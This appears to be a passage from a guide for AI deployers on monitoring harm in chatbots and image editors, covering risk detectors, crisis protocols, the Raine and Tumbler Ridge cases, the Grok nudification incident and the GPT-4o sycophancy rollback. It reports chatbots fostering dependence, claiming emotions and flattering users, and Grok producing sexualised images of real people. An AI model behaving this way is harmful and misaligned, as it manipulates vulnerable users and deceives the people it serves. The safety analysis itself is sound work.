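Some conversations do harm even though each message would pass a moderation check. Suppose a 14-year-old uses the homework helper every evening for two weeks. On the first Monday, she asks about fractions and mentions that her friends have stopped answering her messages. The assistant replies that this must hurt and that she can talk to it any time. By Thursday, she says she finds it easier to talk to than her mother, and it answers that it loves their talks. The next week, she says she is eating lunch alone and hardly sleeping, and it suggests a warm drink before bed. It then writes a thank-you letter for her to give her favourite teacher and a note to go with the headphones she is giving her little brother. On Friday, she asks whether it will remember her, and it promises that it will. Read together, her messages suggest that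 she is becoming isolated and dependent on the assistant, and that she may be at risk of suicide.

No message mentions suicide, and no reply contains dangerous information. But a school counsellor who read the two weeks of messages in one sitting would notice that the girl had withdrawn from her friends, stopped sleeping, given away something she valued and begun to say goodbye. These are well-known warning signs of suicide. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a family move abroad, so the counsellor would start by asking her about them, which the assistant never does.

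Delusions can grow in a similar way. If a man thinks that aircraft are following him, one reply agreeing that a plane flew low does little damage, but fifty such replies may convince him. Emotional dependence is also a pattern across many messages. A child might ask a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her friends and gradually stop talking to them. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives this example in discussing *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a paper on AI companions by the British regulator Ofcom.

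Long conversations can also weaken the model's own safeguards, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. Two months later, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. A deployer can test its application by inserting the same mention of suicide near the start of a conversation and again after 100 exchanges, then comparing the replies.

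### Reading more than one message

One remedy is to give an LLM judge the whole conversation, but this gets expensive. If the judge rereads everything after each of *n* exchanges, it reads *n*(*n* + 1)/2 exchanges in total. For a conversation of 200 exchanges, that is 20,100, compared with 200 if it read each exchange once. Checking after every tenth exchange reduces the total to 2,100 but can delay detection by up to nine exchanges. The judge could also keep a running summary, but the summary might leave out the headphones because they seemed unimportant at the time.

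A judge that reads one chat at a time would still miss the harm building up if the girl opened a new chat each evening. To detect it, the company would have to link chats by account and keep intimate material for longer.

A cheaper method scores each reply separately and then looks for patterns in the scores. For the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm.

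| Risk factor | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Claims of awareness, or of wanting to go on existing | Discussing theories of consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | A childhood, family or career of its own | A clearly framed illustrative story |
| Claiming a physical body | A body, a physical location or senses | Describing its hardware or real tool use |
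| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay for the AI's own sake | Offering to continue later |
| Replacing people | Presenting AI as better than friends, family or professionals | Noting that AI can complement them |
| Promising unconditional agreement | Promising to back the user whatever the evidence | Supporting one particular decision |
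| Encouraging privacy violations | Helping to spy on or expose someone | General discussion of privacy risks |

Akpinar and colleagues call these "risks" rather than "harms" because a detector can observe them in the text. Harm to a user depends on their circumstances and may never appear in a log. One affectionate reply may be harmless, so they don't treat a flag as evidence that a user was harmed.

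### How well the detectors work

Little labelled data of this kind existed, so the researchers generated it. They used questions and short conversations designed to provoke each behaviour, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and collected 47,062 replies. A language model, usually GPT-5.4.2, judged each reply three times for each factor, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels, chosen to include enough rare behaviours, and agreed with 92.4%.

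The simplest detector converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, then computes a weighted sum of them for each factor. A small neural network combines the same numbers in a more complicated way. The LLM judge repeats the procedure that produced the training labels. In the two-stage system, the simplest detector flags suspicious replies and the judge confirms or rejects them. The table gives averages across the eight factors on human-labelled replies held out for testing.

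| | Precision | Share of risky replies caught | F1 | Judge calls avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple classifier | 76% | 74% | 74 | 100% |
| Neural network | 80% | 71% | 71 | 100% |
| LLM judge | 80% | 78% | 77 | 0% |
| Two-stage system | 86% | 76% | 79 | 73% |

The two-stage system scored only slightly higher than the judge, in a test on fewer than 200 replies labelled by one person. Its lower cost is a better reason to choose it, especially where risky replies are rare. On WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, it avoided 97% of judge calls. Every detector did worst on claims of emotion, with an F1 between 53 and 58.

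The detectors had mixed results on other real conversations. In a small set of replies from DelusionEval, a collection of chats linked to users' delusions, a person confirmed 97% of the two-stage system's flags. On excerpts from Replika, a companion app, the estimated precision was about 76%. The judge on its own flagged 27% of Replika's replies for claiming to have a body, largely because of role-play that included stage directions, such as a hug described between asterisks. The researchers had excluded role-play from their training data, and they are unsure whether these flags are mistakes. A companion app would have to decide whether they are before using the detectors, because role-play is much of what its users want.

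The paper's flag rates on ordinary traffic are inconsistent. On about 10,000 WildChat replies, it reports 1.5% for the two-stage system and 0.4% for the judge alone. But the two-stage system flags a reply only when the judge agrees, so it should never flag many more than the judge does. Deployers shouldn't use either rate as a benchmark. The miss rate in real conversations is also unknown, because nobody labelled a representative sample of the unflagged replies.

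### From flags to patterns

Akpinar and colleagues ran the two-stage system on 6,237 replies from 705 DelusionEval conversations to find out whether flags cluster. After a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to do the same. For claims of emotion, the figure was 3.6. The other factors fell between these, except encouraging privacy violations, which was too rare to measure.

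This clustering can occur even if conversations don't get worse as they go on. Suppose that in one conversation in ten, half the replies show a behaviour, at a steady rate throughout, and the other conversations never show it. The average rate is 5%, but the rate just after a flagged reply is 50%, although nothing has changed over time. To detect a build-up, a deployer has to compare early and late replies within the same conversations.

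Clustering makes it easier to distinguish a pattern from a stray false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of replies, a harmless 20-reply conversation will fairly often get one flag but has only about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more. If the detector flags 30% of replies in a worrying 20-reply conversation, the chance of reaching three is 96%. These figures are valid only if errors are independent, which role-play would prevent because the same kind of stage direction could trigger the detector repeatedly. The homework helper's company could track the share of conversations with three or more flags and compare it before and after a model update.

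Akpinar and colleagues warn against using flags to judge particular users or conversations, and they have not yet tested which patterns predict harm. Their eight factors also omit encouraging self-harm and agreeing with a delusion. In the girl's two weeks, the detectors might flag the assistant's claim that it loves their talks, but nothing would lead them to flag the letter or the note. Identifying her would require a separate check of what she writes.

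### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress. The last two columns show how often GPT-5 met the company's standard in automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| | Users in a given week | Messages | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
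| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Possible emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

Platformer calculated that even 0.07% of more than 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so their figures can't be added together. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages also includes implicit ones.

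OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in live traffic. It calls the results initial estimates that may change materially. It accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases. Because it published no error rates for its detectors, false alarms could account for much of these small shares. The detectors could also miss many people who, like the girl, never state their distress outright.

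OpenAI estimates that the October update cut unsatisfactory replies in live traffic by about 65% for the first two kinds of distress and 80% for emotional reliance. The company set the standard and graded the replies itself, but clinicians who compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones.

Newer figures measure different things. For instance, Sharma and colleagues' 2026 figure for severely vulnerable users of Claude is a share of conversations, so it can't be compared with a share of weekly users.

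### Raine v. OpenAI

A California lawsuit may test what a company owes a user when it becomes clear over many conversations that the user is in danger. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that the product was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, under both strict liability (which doesn't require proof of carelessness) and negligence. It also alleges unfair competition and wrongful death, and includes a "survival" claim on behalf of Adam's estate.

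The central allegation is that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's plans and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's lawyers. The family also alleges that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, better detection alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI also had to decide to act on what it detected.

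On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. But the company denies liability for Adam's death.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. The Superior Court of California (2026) listed the case among similar lawsuits it was asked to coordinate, or bring before one judge. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that about two dozen suits had been filed by July, and that lawyers expected at least 50 and possibly years of litigation.

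Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October, alleging that OpenAI's models used flattery and imitated human emotion to build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Claimed emotions are among the behaviours that Akpinar and colleagues count, so a deployer that tracks these behaviours should expect a court to ask how it responded when the counts rose.

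### A working crisis protocol

The American laws on companion chatbots require a protocol for users in crisis but let operators decide much of what it contains. The homework helper's protocol could have five stages.

1. Detection. A quick check reads each message, and a slower one reads the recent history of the account every ten exchanges or whenever the quick check finds something. The system keeps the resulting risk level from one chat to the next, so the girl doesn't start each evening with a clean record.
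2. Response. The assistant stops helping with the note and gently asks her whether she is thinking about suicide. It shouldn't simply refuse to talk, because she has told it that she finds other people harder to talk to. OpenAI redirects sensitive conversations to safer models for this stage.
3. Referral. The application shows a crisis line that operates in her country and accepts text messages, since she may not be able to speak without her family hearing. In the United States, she could text 988. Staff should regularly check that the numbers still work.
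4. Human review. A trained person reads the relevant messages within minutes and decides whether the referral is enough. The reviewer needs the history as well as the message that triggered the alert.
5. Follow-up. When the girl returns, the assistant asks how she is and offers the crisis line again. The reviewer records what happened and when the heightened checks should end.

The fourth stage is the hardest for a small company to provide. If the homework helper has 200,000 weekly users and OpenAI's 0.15% applies to them, about 300 a week will show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rate for children may differ from the rate for ChatGPT's users in general. If only a third of alerts are correct, catching all 300 means reviewing 900 conversations a week, many of them at night. A company that can't staff this should tell users that nobody is watching in real time, and make the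 automatic referral as good as it can.

The company should rehearse the protocol with invented conversations like the girl's and measure how long each stage takes. It should also read a sample of conversations that triggered nothing, to look for missed cases.

### Estimating a user's age

A protocol for a 14-year-old may involve her parents or school, which would be inappropriate for most adults, so the company needs some idea of who is a child. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, conducted in August and September 2026. Among children who had used a chatbot, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, according to Children of the Digital Age. More than a third of these children used chatbots daily, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots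 in UK*.

The two accounts disagree about the age range of the 81% who had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Children of the Digital Age gives it as 8 to 17, and Telecompaper as 11 to 17. The figure doesn't measure harm in either case, and a child who asks for advice during a maths exercise may not describe that as company.

Asking users for their age is unreliable. Nine in ten children aged 8 to 12 use online services with a minimum age of 13, according to Ofcom research reported in STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that ChatGPT therefore estimates age from how old the account is, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and the age the user gave. If an account seems to belong to someone under 18, ChatGPT applies extra protections until the owner proves they are an adult.

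Some adults end up in this version by mistake. To correct the error, they may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI calls such checks "a privacy compromise for adults" that is worth making.

The number of misplaced adults depends on how many users are children. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to children, and the system identifies 90 of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. It will put 45 adults in the children's version, a third of everyone there. The homework helper can avoid most of this problem by treating every user as a child, since few adults will mind if a fractions tutor blocks romantic conversation.

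Restricting only companion apps would miss many of the children who confide in chatbots. The British government announced in June 2026 that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that ChatGPT is overwhelmingly the chatbot that teenagers turn to, and that they treat it as a confidant, not a romantic partner.

### When to alert the police or family

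On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had considered reporting her to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Automated systems had flagged conversations that described gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. OpenAI decided not to report her and contacted the police only after the shooting.

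She evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A ban can make a dangerous person harder to notice, because a new account has none of the old one's history. A company that bans someone over possible violence should therefore look for new accounts and decide at the same time whether anyone else needs to know.

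Other claims about the case remain unproven. The province sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company's reviewers recommended alerting the police, that its leaders refused, and that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

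The conversations had not been made public by then, and OpenAI had refused to give them to the province. In October it went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge how specific the threat was, or whether the police could have acted on it. But OpenAI says its current policy would have sent the content to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026), so the earlier threshold was too high by the company's own later standard.

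Lowering the threshold would lead to more reports of harmless people, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose a service has 10 million users, ten of whom will seriously attack someone this year. If its detectors and reviewers identify eight of the ten and wrongly report only 0.01% of the rest, the police will also receive the names of about 1,000 people who would not have carried out such an attack. Some of them will have been writing thrillers or venting about a boss, and a visit from armed officers could itself cause harm.

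Privacy advocates can fairly object that a report also exposes material the user thought was private, and that detecting a threat requires the company to scan everyone's conversations. People in distress may then say nothing. The girl might never have mentioned her friends if she had thought her mother would hear about it. Others may move to a service with fewer safeguards. Akpinar and colleagues cite research suggesting that blanket suppression of harmful content can push users towards less restrictive platforms.

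Doctors and therapists also break confidentiality in emergencies, and people still confide in them, which supports telling users the rule in advance. The comparison only partly works, since a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while a reviewer may have only a transcript. Nobody can say with confidence how many people would stay silent because of the rule. A fall in disclosures after it was announced could mean that fewer users were in distress or that more were hiding it.

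The best compromise is for a human reviewer to apply a narrow rule. The company would call emergency services when a user appears to have a specific plan to harm themselves or someone else, the means to carry it out and little time left. Less urgent cases would go to a crisis line or, if the user had agreed beforehand, to a trusted contact. For a child, the usual contact would be a parent, but the reviewer must first check whether the child has described abuse at home. If so, a child protection service is a safer choice. The company should send only the messages needed to explain the danger, and record its reasons even when it decides not to report.

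## Why are generated images harder to screen than text?

A photograph and an instruction can each be harmless and still produce an illegal image together. For example, a student uploads a classmate's holiday photo to a photo editor and types "remove the towel", and the editor produces a nude. The original photo shows her wrapped in a beach towel and could appear in a family album, and the same instruction would be harmless with a picture of a bathroom rail. Software that makes such images analyses the outline of the clothed person and renders an invented naked body in its place, according to Batista Cabanas in *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* It needs only one social media photo and takes seconds. The classmate's real face remains in the image, so people at school will recognise her.

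### Checking the prompt

A check that reads only the instruction can't distinguish a towel on a rail from a towel on a classmate. Blocking "remove the towel" frustrates people tidying up bathroom photos, while allowing it lets a student undress a classmate in a picture. The check therefore has to include the photo. A model that reads the photo, the instruction and the company's policy can apply a rule about the result, such as that no edit may expose more of a real person's body.

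Users can also undress someone in a photo through a series of small edits, so the editing tool should compare every request with the original photo as well as the latest version. Some users won't upload a photo at all, because they can type the name of a politician whose face the model learned in training. A list of famous names would catch some of these requests, but it wouldn't protect people who aren't famous, such as a user's classmates.

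Checks before generation matter more for images than for text. If an image-editing tool creates a sexual image of a child and blocks it a second later, the company running it has still created the image, and even keeping the file for review may be a crime.

### Checking the uploaded photograph

Online services have long found child abuse images by comparing uploads with databases of known ones. An ordinary file fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so the databases use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when pictures look similar. PDQ, a method Meta released in 2019, shrinks a picture to a small greyscale grid, measures how the brightness varies across it, and reduces the pattern to 256 bits. Software typically reports a match if at most 31 bits differ from those of a known image. Two unrelated pictures differ by about 128 bits on average, so false matches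 are rare.

Matching works well on old images that people resize, compress and pass around. A newly generated image has no earlier copy in any database, so matching can't find it. The holiday photo would pass too, because it is innocent. Matching is still useful because it can catch the known abuse images that some users will upload, and it can stop a generated image from spreading again once someone has reported it.

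The upload check can also look for children, and the editor can then refuse any change to their clothing. But software can only estimate age from appearance. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, it would mistake about one in four 16-year-olds for adults. To reduce that to one in 20, the editor would have to treat everyone who looks under 21 as a child, including about a quarter of 23-year-olds. That is acceptable for a photo editor, because an adult who can't change her swimsuit in a picture loses very little. A person the model has invented has no real age, so reviewers can only judge how old the figure looks, and they will sometimes disagree.

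### Checking the finished image

A check on the finished image catches what the model drew, including nudity that nobody asked for. It also delays the user less than a check on text, because an image application usually shows the picture all at once instead of streaming it. Video is harder to check because sampling one frame a second could miss brief nudity.

A moderation classifier may cover fewer categories for images than for text, so deployers should check which ones apply to images. OpenAI's free moderation classifier has supported images in only six of its 13 categories, and it scores sexual content involving minors only in text. A company that saw that category in the documentation and assumed it covered images would have no check for sexual images of minors.

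Even a perfect nudity classifier can't detect consent, because a woman and a stranger could edit the same picture of her and end up with identical files. The company running the editing tool could ask for a live selfie and match it to the face in the photo, which would stop most strangers. But the company would then hold biometric data linked to nude pictures. Seck and Maier (2026) warn in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that checking consent creates privacy risks, particularly for groups such as sex workers. A selfie also can't show whether someone pressured the person who took it.

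Most photo-editing apps can avoid the problem by refusing to make any nude images of real people. Some artists and medical users would lose a lawful use, but they could use a specialised product with proper consent checks.

### Marking the image

The marks that EU law now requires on AI-generated content come in two main forms. Signed metadata travels with the file and records which software made it. A watermark is a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. A screenshot loses the metadata, and many websites strip it from uploads. Watermarks usually survive compression and light cropping, but a determined user can damage them, and someone who runs an open model can often turn watermarking off.

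A mark can show where an image came from, but not whether the person in it agreed to it. An image with no mark may still be AI-made. Seck and Maier point out that labelling does little to prevent these images and gives the people in them no redress.

Marks are more useful after a complaint. If the classmate's parents send the picture to the company, it can check for a watermark to confirm that its editor made the picture. The company could also store a perceptual hash of every output with a request number, and use them to find the account responsible without keeping the pictures.

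### What happened with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network, X. X introduced picture editing with Grok in late December 2025. Users could then alter photos of real people with a few words, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. They edited photos of women and children to undress them, put them in sexual poses and sometimes show them being hurt. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough. Because Grok was part of X, users could make and share the images in the same place.

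The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in that period. It used an AI model to find sexualised images, and people reviewed those that seemed to show children. The estimate of 23,000 corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, or one in 200. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

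Vergnolle describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the estimate doesn't support. The group's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. The group also didn't examine the prompts or original photos, so it couldn't tell how many of the 3 million images showed real people who hadn't consented. But even a tenth of the estimate for children, about 2,300 images in less than two weeks, would be a catastrophic failure.

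X first responded publicly by putting the responsibility on users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That may deter some people, but it takes effect only after the image exists. On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but did not make the tool safer. Within a week, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, which is a narrower claim than saying there were no sexualised images of minors. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, X also disputed the allegations. Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome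 development" but kept investigating.

The changes did not stop the images completely. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) repeats a Reuters finding that Grok made sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented. That article appeared in October, but Reuters published tests of this kind in February, so it is weak evidence of what Grok did in the autumn. The finding is still striking because users stated the lack of consent in the prompt, so no check had to infer it.

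Grok had few staff to prevent any of this. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to one estimate.

As a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, X must publish risk assessments, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. Very large platforms must also assess new features before release, and Seck and Maier doubt that X did so in good faith before it launched picture editing. A smaller deployer can make the same mistake if it assesses its chatbot but not an image feature added later.

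### Investigations and lawsuits

Neither of the two main investigations into X had reached a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, so the case concerns X as the platform where people saw the images. Ofcom also announced that month an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices it controlled.

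In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, but that fault had little to do with Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. It can fine a service and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it or internet providers to block it.

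The European Commission has been investigating X under the Digital Services Act since January. Vergnolle sees the case as a test of the whole law, because child abuse material is the most clearly illegal content. If the Commission can't act effectively here, it will have more trouble with disinformation or addictive design.

Data protection cases may matter more to small deployers. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's photos and whether it assessed the risks beforehand. The British data protection regulator is also investigating. Privacy International explains that these authorities treat the images as possible misuse of personal data as well as harmful content. The same reasoning would apply to a photo editor with 500 users, since a classmate's picture is personal data whatever the company's size.

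In the United States, plaintiffs allege that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and failed to install standard guardrails. No court appears to have ruled on either claim.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers video and audio. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, well above the maximum for breaking the Act's transparency rules.

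A provider may not offer a system intended for making such material. It also may not offer a general-purpose image tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. In the law's recitals, the European Union lists measures that could count:

- removing harmful material from the training data
- training the model to refuse
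- filtering prompts and finished images
- restricting how people may use the system
- detecting abuse, and acting on reports of it

The measures must suit the particular system and match the state of the art. They must "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try workarounds that need no significant technical modification. If users bypass the safeguards, the provider must respond.

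Seck and Maier are right that no safeguard stops every such image, so leaving out a maximum miss rate is sensible in one respect. But two companies could read "sufficiently reduce" very differently. The photo editor's company should keep its test results, the number of requests it blocked, each complaint and the date it fixed each fault. Without these records, it would struggle to show that it had done enough.

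Deployers have a narrower duty. They may not use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, whether by choosing a tool without safeguards or by bypassing the safeguards of another. A deployer does not breach this duty by generating such material accidentally, or by lawfully using a tool whose provider neglected its safeguards. The narrower duty will not help the photo editor's company much if, like the pharmacy, it is also a provider. The student may not count as a deployer because his use is personal, so criminal law is the more likely way to hold him responsible.

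For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Seck and Maier noted that the earlier drafts might not cover many of Grok's images, such as those of women in bikinis, and the final recitals also leave out partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Soares quotes digital violence researcher Silvia Semenzin, who gives the example of AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. A photo editor's content policy should therefore be stricter than the ban, for instance by prohibiting edits that remove any clothing from a real person without permission.

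The ban also doesn't cover edits to existing intimate pictures, such as changing the background, provided that the edit doesn't expose more or change the sexual activity shown. Systems meant for making intimate images of real people need a reliable way to collect and prove consent. Semenzin argues that the person who makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, because otherwise victims must prove they didn't consent while the picture is already circulating.

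### Doubts about enforcement

On the day the EU's ban on AI "nudification" took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' operators had known the date for months.

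Many national authorities were not ready to enforce the ban. Soares reported in June that only eight member states had designated an authority, and that even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. Italy and Denmark were among the few that had done so. The Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

Many sites are small and run from outside the EU, where a fine is hard to collect. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Twenty-two members appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to a nudifying tool. The researchers want app stores, payment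 companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties of their own, since a site needs all of them to reach paying customers.

The European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A company that sells a photo editor through an app store can expect questions from the store as well as from a regulator.

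### Removing an image within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Perceptual hashes are well suited to finding these copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement. Shultz and colleagues note that Britain now also has a 48-hour limit, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

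The duty applies mainly to services that host what their users post. It would cover X, but probably not an editor that returns each picture only to the person who asked for it. If the editor added a public gallery, the company would need to check again whether the duty applies. Civil liberties groups object that the Act has weak protection against false requests, so platforms may delete lawful pictures to be safe. But 48 hours is a long time for a victim, whose whole school could have seen the picture by then.

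Even a company the Act doesn't cover should let people complain without an account. The classmate never used the editor, so a "report" button inside the app doesn't help her.

### Testing without breaking the law

A company can't test for child abuse material the way it tests for other harms. To learn whether its image-editing tool makes such images, someone would have to try to produce one, and might commit a serious crime by succeeding. Under US federal law, even a computer-generated image can be illegal if it is indistinguishable from a photo of a real child, and there is no general exception for safety research. A company that becomes aware of apparent abuse material on its service must also report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

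The EU's ban has an exception for testers who check whether a system complies with it, but only where national law provides a defence for such testing. A test that is lawful in one member state could therefore be a crime in another. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers, such as AI developers and child protection charities, examine models for this risk. A British company should find out whether those rules are in force, and whether it is authorised, before testing.

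A company can run some tests without using or producing abuse images. With legal advice, it can disconnect the image model and send forbidden requests to the prompt check alone, so no picture can result. It can add the hash of a harmless picture to its own copy of the abuse database and confirm that uploading the picture triggers an alert. It can also test the two parts of the image check separately, the age estimate on ordinary photos of clothed children and the nudity detection on pictures of consenting adults.

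If both halves work, that suggests the editor should block the combination, but a classifier that has never seen the two together could do worse on them than on either alone. A deployer should therefore ask its model provider for written results from a body that can legally run the full test. Otherwise, the deployer will have to release the editor without knowing the miss rate for the worst images the editor could make.

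## How does harm monitoring fit with accuracy and quality monitoring?

Good quality scores can hide harm, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users who tried the update liked it, but it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

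OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no measurements. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin also blamed a system message (standing instructions to the model) that "had unintended behavior effects".

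Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. It then tried the new model with a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences and usage were also positive. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Despite their concerns, OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

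Users generally approve of sycophantic responses, so a user test was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, especially a test that relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had helped train the update.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. It also said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. A small deployer can easily copy this last rule. The pharmacy could let an experienced pharmacist stop a release by giving a written reason, without needing a metric to support it.

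### A few lines of old instructions

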